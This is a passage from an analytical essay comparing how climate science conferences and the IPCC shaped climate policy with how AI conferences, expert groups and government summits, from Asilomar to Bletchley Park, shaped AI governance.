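Unlike the members of the American panel, the scientists at Villach attended in a personal capacity. Many worked for governments, but the organisers asked them, in Bruce's words, to "shed their national policy perspectives". The American panel existed because of an act of Congress on carbon-intensive fuels, and the Department of Energy managed most of the research in the panel's field. The panel's members had to consider what the United States might do. Nobody at Villach would have to carry out the group's recommendations or defend them to a legislature.

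The sponsors also wanted policy advice. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), urged the participants to encourage debate on "a radical shift away from fossil fuel consumption". UNEP's 1985 long-range plan already called for a climate convention. Jasanoff worries about this situation, in which a sponsor chooses the question and gets the answer it hoped for. But the same three organisations had sponsored the cautious conference of 1980, so sponsorship alone cannot explain the bolder advice of 1985 either.

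In March 1985, governments also adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which Tolba's agency had brokered. Two years earlier, the American panel had doubted that a treaty on carbon dioxide was realistic, because so few international environmental agreements had worked. The most prominent success it could name was the nuclear test ban. Thomas Malone, an American meteorologist who had recommended "caution not panic" to Congress in 1984, said at Villach that he had changed his mind and that it was time to start on a convention. He mentioned the ozone agreement as well as the other gases.

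Finally, many participants were new to the evidence. Besides climatologists, the sponsors had invited engineers, biologists and government scientists who worked on practical problems. An Alberta official had asked Bruce whether the province was "throwing good money after bad" by rescuing farms from drought if the area was going to stay dry. People with questions like this had less patience with a recommendation for more research.

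Deciding whether to act on uncertain evidence is a value judgement, not a scientific one, as the climatologist Stephen Schneider later told American senators. The participants from the Department of Energy thought the uncertainties were too great and wanted a weaker statement. Everyone else seems to have accepted the conference statement, and scholars have since described the group as the core of an epistemic community. But Hughes (2024) points out in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* that scientists became recognised climate experts partly by attending such conferences, so the meetings helped create the community that is supposed to explain them.

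### One adviser and the Brundtland report

The organisers did very little to publicise the conclusions. According to Bruce, UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) used the conference report mainly as an internal document. It got more attention in the United States than it might have because Department of Energy officials complained about it when they returned. In West Germany the physical society warned of a "climate catastrophe" a month after the conference, and the press illustrated the story with Cologne Cathedral under the North Sea. The climatologist Egon Degens had been at Villach and took part in the society's discussions. But the society had been studying the subject since the early 1980s and might well have published the same warning without him.

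The best evidence of Villach's influence concerns Gordon Goodman, who directed the Beijer Institute in Stockholm. Goodman was a leading participant at Villach and advised the World Commission on Environment and Development on energy. The UN General Assembly had set up the commission in 1983, and the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland chaired it. Several people who followed the commission's work credit Goodman with drafting the climate passages in its report, *Our Common Future* (1987). These passages draw almost entirely on Villach, and several paragraphs paraphrase and cite its conclusions.

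Franz also searched the commission's list of contributors for other likely people, such as the conference chairs and the editors of the background report, and found none of them. That leaves one known route from the conference to the commission, but the evidence for it is good, because the same person took part in both and the text names its source. Few of the claims about Pugwash are as well supported.

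The report went through six printings in its first year. When the commission presented it to the General Assembly in 1987, it set off a long discussion of climate change, including a notable speech by the delegate from the Maldives. The commission was writing about environmental problems in general and would probably have mentioned the climate even without Goodman. Goodman most likely added the date, the urgency and the recommendations.

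### A speed limit for warming

In July 1986 the three sponsors set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, the task force that the Villach conference had asked for. *Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases Established Jointly by WMO, UNEP, and ICSU* (Potter, 1986) lists seven members, of whom only one, an Egyptian, was from a developing country. They were to review new studies every two years and periodically assess the gases and their effects. Bolin, a member, later said that the group had "no money and no muscle". *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) adds that it did not have to report to governments, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies. One observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

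Goodman, another member, found money elsewhere, through a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. He and two American scientists, Michael Oppenheimer and George Woodwell, used it to organise two workshops in late 1987. About fifty experts met at Villach to work out how warming would affect different regions. A smaller group, including officials from several governments, then met at Bellagio in Italy to discuss policy.

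The Bellagio group proposed that the world should warm by no more than 0.1 °C a decade and that the sea should rise by no more than 20 to 50 millimetres a decade. The temperature limit came mainly from estimates of how fast tree species can migrate. At that rate, it would take 150 years to warm by 1.5 °C, the lowest estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. The group calculated that keeping to the limit could require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to 66 per cent.

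Participants told Franz that they chose targets to give governments a yardstick. Agrawala doubts that science could support one threshold for so many different ecosystems and economies, and he thinks scientists were not qualified to decide what pace of change is "tolerable". His first objection is hard to answer. The second would apply to almost any safety limit, including the containment levels chosen at Asilomar, and governments remained free to reject the threshold.

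They did reject it, but the technical work lasted longer. In its first report on the impacts of climate change, the IPCC generally took its climate scenarios from the 1987 Villach workshop.

### Toronto and the hot summer

Canada wanted to lead on global environmental issues, and in May 1986 its environment minister offered to host a conference on the atmosphere. By February 1987 the planners had decided to use the results of the coming workshops. Jäger wrote the background paper, and the organisers briefed the working group chairs on it before the conference began.

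Only 73 of the 341 delegates who met in Toronto on 27 June 1988 were physical scientists. Another 138 were politicians, diplomats, officials or policy and legal advisers, 50 came from industry and the energy sector, and 50 were environmental activists. The final statement of the World Conference on The Changing Atmosphere (1988) called for carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005, "as an initial global goal".

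The figure did not come from Bellagio, and Franz heard three accounts of its origin. One was that environmental groups had pushed it through, and another was that it was a compromise between what the science required and what some governments would accept. The third was that the energy working group had calculated it, expecting 10 per cent from greater efficiency and 10 per cent from cleaner supplies. The statement divides the cut in the same way, which supports the third account but does not rule out pressure from the activists. The delegates also acknowledged that stabilising carbon dioxide in the air would take cuts of more than 50 per cent. They appear to have taken the idea of a dated target from the scientists and chosen the number based on what looked achievable.

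The Toronto conference coincided with a severe heatwave in the United States. That month the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress he was 99 per cent certain that the warming of the 1980s was not a chance event. So many reporters came to the conference that the organisers had to add press rooms. Schneider was pleased by the attention but complained that most of the stories about the heat and the greenhouse effect contained very little science.

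The weather helps explain why the Toronto conference became famous when Villach had gone almost unnoticed, and why national leaders found climate change hard to avoid afterwards. It cannot explain why the conference took place, since Canada had offered to host it two years earlier, or what the Brundtland report contained. Kingdon's account of policy windows fits this quite well, because specialists already had a proposal when the public started paying attention. Without the earlier meetings, reporters would still have covered the drought, but they would probably have had no international target to write about.

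The Toronto conference also changed who worked on climate change. Campaign groups had not made it a priority, partly because it fitted badly with their existing campaigns. For example, some delegates at Toronto wanted to reconsider nuclear power, which several large groups opposed. The groups' representatives started talking at the conference, and those talks led to the Climate Action Network, an international alliance of such groups.

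### Why governments wanted their own panel

Oppenheimer later wrote that the Bellagio report provided a basis for Toronto's recommendations and that Toronto in turn gave impetus to the creation of the IPCC. But WMO's executive council had already asked for an intergovernmental assessment in June 1987, five months before Bellagio and a year before Toronto, so the claim about the IPCC fails what Collier calls a hoop test. The delegates at Toronto even asked governments to support the IPCC's work. The conference and the hot summer may have increased interest in the panel, but they did not cause the decision to create it.

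Agrawala traces that decision to Washington. After Villach, Tolba wrote to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, to urge action, and in 1986 a board of several agencies discussed his letter. They disagreed about nearly everything:

- The Department of Energy objected that the Villach report was "not prepared by government officials". It also had a grievance, because it had competed with the Villach organisers for the same scientists and had failed to interest the conference in its own assessment.
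- The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and did not want expensive policies.
- The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a convention, but wanted governments to take part in settling the science first.

With an assessment by government-nominated experts, the Department of Energy got official scientists, the White House got time, and the other two got a process that might end in a treaty. The United States was the largest funder of the UN system, and WMO and UNEP took up its proposal in 1987. American officials also wanted to stop Tolba from controlling climate negotiations as he had controlled those on ozone. Hughes notes a rival account, in which the panel emerged from informal conversations at WMO's 1987 congress. Both accounts could be true if Americans played a large part in those conversations.

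The 1985 conference therefore helped bring about the IPCC, but partly by provoking officials who thought independent scientists had gone too far. Other governments distrusted the advisory group for similar reasons and wanted a forum that included their own scientists. They also had more to lose than in the ozone talks, because limits on carbon dioxide affect the energy supply of whole economies, whereas the CFC industry is small.

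The IPCC held its first session in November 1988 and elected Bolin as chairman. Britain chaired its working group on science, the Soviet Union the one on impacts, and the United States the one on responses. Scientists write the long reports, and government delegates approve the short summaries for policymakers. People have since suggested copying this procedure for AI. The panel made line-by-line approval a formal rule in 1993, but approval could be painful even before then. A British diplomat recalled that the 1990 session in Sweden ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium.

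Haas thinks governments designed the IPCC to regain control over scientists who had pushed the issue up the agenda too quickly. The American debate is good evidence for his claim about motives. But Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the treaty negotiations, believed that taking part in the IPCC taught officials about the problem and made them willing to negotiate, and that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without it. Agrawala treats Ripert as a witness with no stake in the panel, although Ripert had chaired one of its committees.

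Both may be right. In 1990 the IPCC's science group predicted that the world would warm faster in the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. By most accounts, this prediction did a lot to start the treaty negotiations. The scientists at Villach had made a very similar prediction five years earlier, but governments had not approved it.

### What the 1992 convention left out

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate. The Toronto delegates had already called the stabilisation of carbon dioxide "an imperative goal". In 1990 the Second World Climate Conference's *Conference Statement* had set the long-term goal of halting the build-up of greenhouse gases at a level that minimised risks to society and ecosystems.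 More specific proposals did worse:

| Proposal | What the convention contains instead |
|---|---|
| Warming of at most 0.1 °C a decade (Bellagio) | No number, only a wish to stabilise the gases soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally |
| Sea-level rise of at most 20 to 50 mm a decade (Bellagio) | No limit |
| A 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide by 2005 (Toronto) | A non-binding aim for developed countries to return emissions to 1990 levels |
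| A World Atmosphere Fund, paid for partly by a levy on fossil fuels in industrialised countries (Toronto) | A promise of money from developed countries, without a levy |
| One convention as a framework for climate, ozone, acid rain and other air pollution (Toronto) | A treaty on climate only |

The phrase about ecosystems resembles the reasoning behind the Bellagio limit, which also started from how fast nature can adapt. The workshop may have influenced the phrase, but ecologists elsewhere could easily have suggested the same idea.

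Governments mostly dropped the proposals that set a number or named a source of funds, and kept the general goal. Agrawala attributes this to strong opposition to binding limits from the American fossil fuel industry and the United States' refusal to support them. In the ozone talks, by contrast, most rich countries and eventually the main companies wanted an agreement. He doubts that a better assessment would have changed the outcome. Industrialised countries did not agree on binding targets until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.

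### Missing countries and global averages

The scientists at Villach came from 29 countries, but according to Agrawala most were from developed ones. The early IPCC had a similar imbalance. Hughes counts 11 developing countries among the 30 at its first session. Participation then grew. Agrawala counts countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, and finds that 14 took part in 1988, 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995. The overview of the IPCC's first assessment acknowledges that there were "governments that could not participate in all Working Groups".

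Money was one obstacle to developing countries' participation. In 1989 the panel spent about $254,000 on 85 trips for their experts, about $3,000 a trip. A special committee also blamed a shortage of trained scientists, poor information and weak coordination between ministries. Bolin saw the risk early and told a colleague that many countries "simply do not trust assessments" in which their own scientists and policymakers have had no part.

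This distrust changed where the climate convention was negotiated. Tolba hoped to prepare it quietly, in a small task force of officials and legal experts like the one that had worked on ozone. Agrawala reports that Brazil and Mexico were suspicious of the IPCC and therefore of the task force. They argued that climate change was a question of development and not just a technical matter, and pressed for the General Assembly to take over, which it did in 1990. Countries that had played little part in defining the problem could at least move the negotiations to a body where every state had a seat.

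They also objected to the definition. Clark Miller, a scholar of science and policy whose work Hughes discusses, argues that scientists had once used "climate" mostly for the long-term weather of particular regions. By the late 1980s they were describing a single global system, which suited international organisations because it gave them a global problem to manage. A global average is a sensible way to describe warming, since carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, but it doesn't show who caused the warming.

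If a country of 10 million people and a country of 100 million each emit 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, they contribute equally to the global total, but the first emits 20 tonnes per person and the second 2. A uniform 20 per cent cut would leave the smaller country with 16 tonnes per person and the larger one with 1.6. The totals also depend on the period counted. In IPCC sessions, developing countries wanted the summaries to emphasise that most past emissions had come from the industrialised world, while industrialised countries preferred to emphasise that most future emissions would come from developing ones. Both statements were defensible, but they implied that different people should pay.

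Experts sometimes did address the different responsibilities of rich and poor countries. The Toronto statement describes climate change as "induced by the prosperous" and gives industrialised countries the main responsibility for dealing with it. It also says that developing countries would need to use considerably more energy. None of the general conclusions Franz reports from Villach goes this far. The 1992 convention includes the principle that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", which is at least consistent with the idea that wider participation changed how the problem was defined.

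Averages caused the most trouble when the IPCC estimated the cost of climate damage. For its second assessment, in 1995, economists calculated the social costs of warming by valuing a human life at $1.5 million in OECD countries and $150,000 in developing ones. By this method, 1,000 deaths in a developing country cost the same as 100 deaths in an OECD country. Reviewers could object, but each chapter's authors decided how to handle their comments. In July 1995 government delegates refused to approve the working group's report, the first time this had happened to the IPCC.

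## What did AI's early conferences and advisory groups change, from 2015 to 2019?

In January 2015 AI researchers began to hold large meetings about the dangers of their technology. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit founded the year before, organised private conferences in Puerto Rico and then at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. In 2018 the European Commission and the OECD each appointed an expert group. The private conferences led to research grants, a list of principles and many new contacts among the people who attended, but their only visible influence on binding law is indirect and weak. The European Union's AI Act contains wording from both expert groups, though it leaves out some of what their members cared about most.

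### A research agenda and $10 million

About 80 people posed for the group photograph at the Puerto Rico conference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), they discussed law, economics, when human-level AI might arrive, and whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, was science or fiction. The organisers excluded journalists, and participants could not share one another's remarks without permission. The programme and biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) list at least nine people from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, including Google's general counsel.

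The conference produced a paper on research priorities and an open letter calling for work on safe and beneficial AI. Belfield reports that more than 8,000 people signed the letter. The two documents framed the danger as a research problem, with AI researchers in charge of solving it. The letter was easy to sign because it called for more work in the signatories' own field, whereas biologists had used their 1974 letter to ask scientists to stop certain experiments.

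Within days Elon Musk, who had spoken at the conference, gave $10 million for such research, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that helped organise the meeting. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, won about $7 million, or roughly $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, gave just under $1.2 million of this. The teams planned to study how AI systems could learn what people want and explain their decisions, and how to keep weapons under human control.

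The grants are the best-documented effect of the private conferences. Musk said he was committing the money because leading AI researchers had said safety was important. But he already advised CSER and had publicly warned about AI, so he might have paid for similar work without the letter.

### Twenty-three principles

The Asilomar conference of January 2017 lasted two and a half days and followed a workshop for the grant holders. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 155 attendees, almost the same number as in 1975. They included Musk, Google's co-founder Larry Page, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. Musk and Open Philanthropy were among the sponsors.

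The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were written. The institute's staff read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions and condensed it into draft principles. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the draft. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote it again, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle. The organisers then surveyed everyone on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

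If all 155 people answered, 16 objections were enough to reject a principle. Such a rule favours wording that is hard to object to. For example, the participants agreed that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", although campaigners had been asking for an international ban since 2013. Another principle requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that improve or copy themselves, but doesn't specify any. The 1975 statement was specific enough for a biologist to find out whether a frog experiment needed a safety cabinet.

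The participants behind a 90 per cent vote could also be worried about different things. The computer scientist Dan Weld signed the principles and agreed with one that warned against assuming an upper limit on AI's abilities. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was imminent, and he was "much more worried about job loss".

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles*, the list is widely recognised as "formative" for later work on AI ethics and governance. Belfield, who worked at CSER, notes that more than a dozen other sets of principles followed. But their timing alone doesn't show that Asilomar prompted them, and some of the organisations had other reasons to publish principles. Google published its principles in June 2018, when it was trying to end a staff revolt over a military contract.

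### California agrees unanimously

The principles came closest to becoming law in California. In April 2018, State Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution supporting them as guiding values for AI development and related policy. The Senate adopted it by 39 votes to 0 that August, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), and the Assembly passed it with no votes against. The Future of Life Institute added the legislature to its list of the principles' supporters in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

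The resolution created no duties, budget or office. Its later history suggests that legislators were not very attached to it. In 2023 the Assembly voted 74 to 0 for an almost identical text, but Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) records no action after the text went to a Senate committee on 23 August. That same day, the state filed the California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023), which endorsed a different set of principles, the Biden administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights".

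Nobody registered support for or opposition to the 2023 Asilomar resolution, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). Lobbyists would probably have taken a position if they had expected it to cost anyone money. The related bills that the committee listed from that year would have had practical effects. Most dealt with automated decisions, for example by requiring an inventory of the high-risk systems that state agencies used. Legislators could evidently endorse one framing of AI risk while drafting bills based on another.

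### The complaint about democracy

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the 2017 conference repeated the main fault of the 1975 one. In both years, they argue, invited specialists decided what the risks were and left everyone else to react. The phrase in their title comes from Hurlbut, who thinks the public should help decide what a technology is for, and not leave it to people who stand to profit.

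They also argue that the AI conference promoted longtermism, a movement that gives great moral weight to people in the distant future, and so drew attention away from present harms such as surveillance and biased decisions. They argue too that it strengthened companies' control over AI governance. On the second point they can quote Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 conference and warned in 2008 that it would be "simply too late" for such an exercise once corporate scientists dominated a field.

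The organisers could correct some of Blue and Hogan's facts. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000 and say that Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, was missing, but the institute lists about 155 attendees, including her. Kate Crawford, another critic, spoke on the law panel, and people from the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch were among those who led policy discussions. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and one of the organisers, praised the "very diverse mix of people" in *Francesca Rossi Interview* (Conn, 2017). Only five of the 23 principles are about longer-term issues. Others cover privacy, court decisions and sharing the wealth that AI creates, so the agenda was much broader than in 1975.

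None of this answers the criticism about who made the decisions. The institute chose the guests, wrote the first draft and set the level of support needed to adopt a principle. Critics could speak on a panel, but they would have needed the support of 90 per cent of those present to add a principle. The programme included a three-hour session on jobs but no speaker from a trade union.

The organisers can defend their intentions on company control better than they can defend the text of their 2017 principles. In a February 2026 statement, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that safety must not depend on "a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to act, so he clearly does not want to keep governments out. But a company could sign the principles without changing anything it did, and several research leaders at large companies signed them.

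### Fifty-two experts in Brussels

The European Commission chose its High-Level Expert Group on AI from about 500 applicants. It announced in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) that the group would write ethics guidelines and that its recommendations "will feed into the policy development process". The Future of Life Institute had no comparable arrangement with anyone to feed recommendations into policy.

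The members were hardly more representative of the public than the guests at Asilomar. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 members from companies and their lobbying associations, ten from consumer and civil rights organisations, and four experts in ethics, out of 52. Of the 50 members at the end, 23 were from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies, according to Breton (2022) in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, thought the group "too industry-dominated" and found it remarkable that it had no academic expert on data protection.

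The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented its final guidelines in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the central idea: AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. The group derived seven requirements from this:

- control by people, who can oversee a system and overrule it
- reliability and protection against attack
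- respect for privacy, and careful handling of data
- openness about how a system works and reaches its decisions
- fair treatment of different groups
- benefit to society and the environment
- someone who answers for the results

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz who sat on the group for the European University Association, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that robust AI will make a dishonest company better at being dishonest. He told Forschung & Lehre (2021) that Europe had already lost parts of the technology race to America and China, and hoped it could sell ethical AI. The framing promised consumers protection and companies a market, so both could accept it, which may be why it lasted.

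### What happened to the red lines

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed several. Metzinger says that industry members then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document, and it was, along with the word "non-negotiable". The final text has "concerns" and "tensions" to weigh against one another. Pachl gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

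Two members gave accounts that agree, which is decent evidence, although both had lost the argument. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) supports Metzinger, but Haggstrom had helped him write passages that the group dropped. AlgorithmWatch, which published Klöver and Fanta's article in English, was a member of the group.

At least one cut seems to have come from academics rather than industry. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of human control. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The group reduced it to a footnote recording that many members considered such risks unrealistic.

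Metzinger predicted in 2019 that only the next Commission could set real red lines. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, does contain some of his:

| Proposed red line | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Prohibits it where it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Identifying people automatically by their faces | Prohibits live use by police in public places, with exceptions |
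| AI systems that operate in disguise | Requires that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Nothing, since the Act does not cover military systems |

The lobbyists' success in April 2019 was therefore partly temporary. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting the group's second report, on policy and investment, and that June the group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals.

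### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The group's influence on the Act's requirements is easier to show than its influence on the prohibitions. The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's April 2021 proposal stated that the minimum requirements for high-risk systems derived from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested. This is close to a smoking gun in Collier's sense. The Act has articles on human oversight, data governance, transparency and robustness, and its preamble lists all seven of the group's requirements as non-binding principles. The Act's stated purpose includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI.

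The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, an approach with more than one possible source. In its second report, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI recommended several classes of risk, with stronger rules for higher ones and special caution about "unacceptable" risks. Four months later Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a separate expert body, proposed a five-level scale, from no special rules to a ban. The Act has a similar structure. But product safety law had long treated riskier goods more strictly, so officials might have chosen this approach without either group.

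The prohibitions had other supporters. European data protection authorities and campaign groups demanded limits on facial recognition while the law was being negotiated. The final ban on social scoring is also broader than the Commission's first version, which covered only public authorities. It would be hard to separate the influence of Metzinger's workshops from that of the campaigns and negotiations.

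The Commission did not always follow its experts' advice, either. In February 2020 it published a White Paper on AI regulation. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, concluded in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to them. According to Peschl, they liked the White Paper's emphasis on trustworthiness but found ethics almost absent from it.

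### The OECD supplies a definition

The OECD's group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. In May 2019 the OECD's member countries and six others adopted five legally non-binding principles for trustworthy AI. These cover many of the same topics as the European guidelines, and the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them a month later.

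What lawmakers borrowed was the OECD's definition of an AI system. The wording about objectives makes the borrowing easy to follow:

| Text | How it describes the system's objectives |
|---|---|
| OECD principles, May 2019 | "a given set of human-defined objectives" |
| US National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | The same words |
| European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | The same words |
| OECD's revised definition, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
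| EU AI Act, 2024 | The same words as the revision |

Two sets of drafters would be unlikely to independently write the phrase "a given set of human-defined objectives". The European expert group had published its own definition in 2019, which described systems "given a complex goal", but the Commission did not use it. A shared international definition is useful for trade, and according to the Act's preamble, the EU wanted to stay close to the work of international organisations.

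The EU also influenced the OECD, which revised its definition of AI in the last weeks of the negotiations over the AI Act, partly so that the EU could use it. The OECD's experts had also drawn on the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who both helped organise the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences.

A definition of AI determines which systems a law covers, but not which of them are dangerous. That probably helped the definition spread, because governments that disagreed about facial recognition or job losses could still agree on what an AI system was.

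### Did it help to have a government waiting?

On this record, the appointed groups did far more to shape binding rules than the private conferences. An obvious explanation is that somebody had asked for their advice. The evidence supports little more than that, because although the Commission had promised to use the group's work, it had no duty to follow it and ignored parts of it for two years.

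Official attention alone did not turn expert recommendations into law. The California legislature could have written binding rules in 2018, but it unanimously welcomed the Asilomar principles instead. The European Commission, by contrast, was already considering legislation and needed material for it. Ursula von der Leyen promised an AI law before she became Commission president in 2019, so the EU would probably have had one without the expert group, though with a different list of requirements. The Commission had also picked the group's members and set their task, which makes it less surprising that it could use the result.

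The comparison is also a little unfair to the Future of Life Institute, which asked for research in 2015 and got it. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), one of the organisers describes how much serious technical work on safety had appeared between the two conferences. He held a grant himself, but the amount of such work did grow.

The two routes overlapped somewhat. In 2018 Floridi and a dozen co-authors, including Dignum and Rossi, published AI4People, a privately organised framework that condensed six existing sets of principles, including the Asilomar list, into five principles. Floridi, Dignum and Rossi were all members of the Commission's group, whose guidelines drew on AI4People for their four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first three are old ideas from medical ethics, so little that was distinctive about the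 Asilomar list reached the guidelines. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and paid for the Puerto Rico conference, was also a member of the group, but the guidelines still put the risks that most worried his institute in the footnote.

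## How did government summits define AI risk, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi?

In November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and warned that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In February 2026, nearly all the same governments endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Governments also met in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025.

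The Bletchley declaration refers to AI safety 15 times, Seoul's 14 times, Paris's 6 times and New Delhi's not at all, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The count is a crude measure, because governments can mention safety many times without promising anything. But the hosts' aims also moved away from safety.

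| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's aim | Safe development of frontier AI | More cooperation on safety (co-hosted by the UK) | Public interest, sustainability, access to infrastructure | Wider use of AI, especially in poorer countries |
| Stated scope | The most capable general-purpose models | "Safe, innovative and inclusive AI" | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI | Skills, access, science, energy, growth, trust |
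| Words for danger | Misuse, loss of control, "catastrophic" harm | Still mainly safety | Less about safety, more about human rights and sustainability | "Security aspects" |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in 2024) | 10 countries and the EU | 57 or 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 86 countries and two organisations at first, more later |
| Main products | Plans for government testing, an international scientific report | A network of testing institutes, company safety commitments | The statement, a reporting framework for AI companies | Two company commitments, several voluntary platforms |

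### Where the UK got "frontier AI"

AI researchers had long talked loosely about the frontier of their field. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed "frontier AI" as a category for regulators in *Frontier AI Regulation*. It covered highly capable general models that might threaten public safety, for which they proposed safety standards, registration and possibly licences. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce, set up that spring, the Frontier AI Taskforce.

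The term and its link with danger were therefore several months old when the delegates arrived. People at the companies that built the models had helped to spread it. The British government also defined it in a discussion paper the week before the summit, using almost the same words that the delegates adopted. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes some narrower systems that could cause harm.

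Anderljung and colleagues had made danger part of their definition, whereas the Bletchley definition mostly compares a model with other models, which causes problems as models improve. Suppose a model released in 2024 could help someone make a pathogen. If "today" in the definition means the current date, the model stops being frontier AI once better ones appear, although it is no safer. If "today" means November 2023, many ordinary models now qualify. Legislators would have to choose between these readings, though diplomats could leave the question open.

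### Why the summit had a narrow scope

The UK convened the Bletchley Park summit to find "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI" (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). British officials argued that other bodies already dealt with the rest of AI governance or consisted mainly of rich countries, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nine of the countries at the summit, including China, Kenya and Indonesia, belonged to none of the three main existing forums.

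Before the summit, UK officials arranged 24 events with academics, businesses and charities, which they summarised in *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Participants broadly agreed with the government about frontier risks. They also raised deepfakes, fraud, job losses, discrimination and autonomous weapons, and pointed out that some of these dangers did not depend on the most advanced models. The government still kept the summit "predominantly focused" on frontier AI.

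The guest list may have narrowed the subject further. CSIS noted that the discussion of cyberattacks seemed to cover only criminals and other non-state groups, although China was a major concern for people in Washington working on AI and cybersecurity. The host had worked hard to get China to attend, so it had good reason to avoid an argument about state hacking.

### A paragraph for bias, privacy and rights

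The Bletchley signatories went beyond the host's scope. They noted that people already used AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there too. They recognised a need to deal with human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy, and described all these issues as "critically important".

But they only welcomed efforts to deal with the wider issues in "existing fora", and set out a two-part agenda for frontier AI alone. Governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop policies based on those risks, including safety tests. In Entman's terms, the declaration defines bias and privacy as part of the problem but offers almost no remedy for them. It still went further than the biologists did in 1975, when they left ownership out altogether.

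Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, criticized the summit's narrow scope in a speech at the US embassy in London on its first day. She asked whether losing a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for an old person. Her example resembles the complaint about Medicaid software in Texas. An ordinary system that decides who gets benefits would not count as frontier AI, even if it wrongly refused many people.

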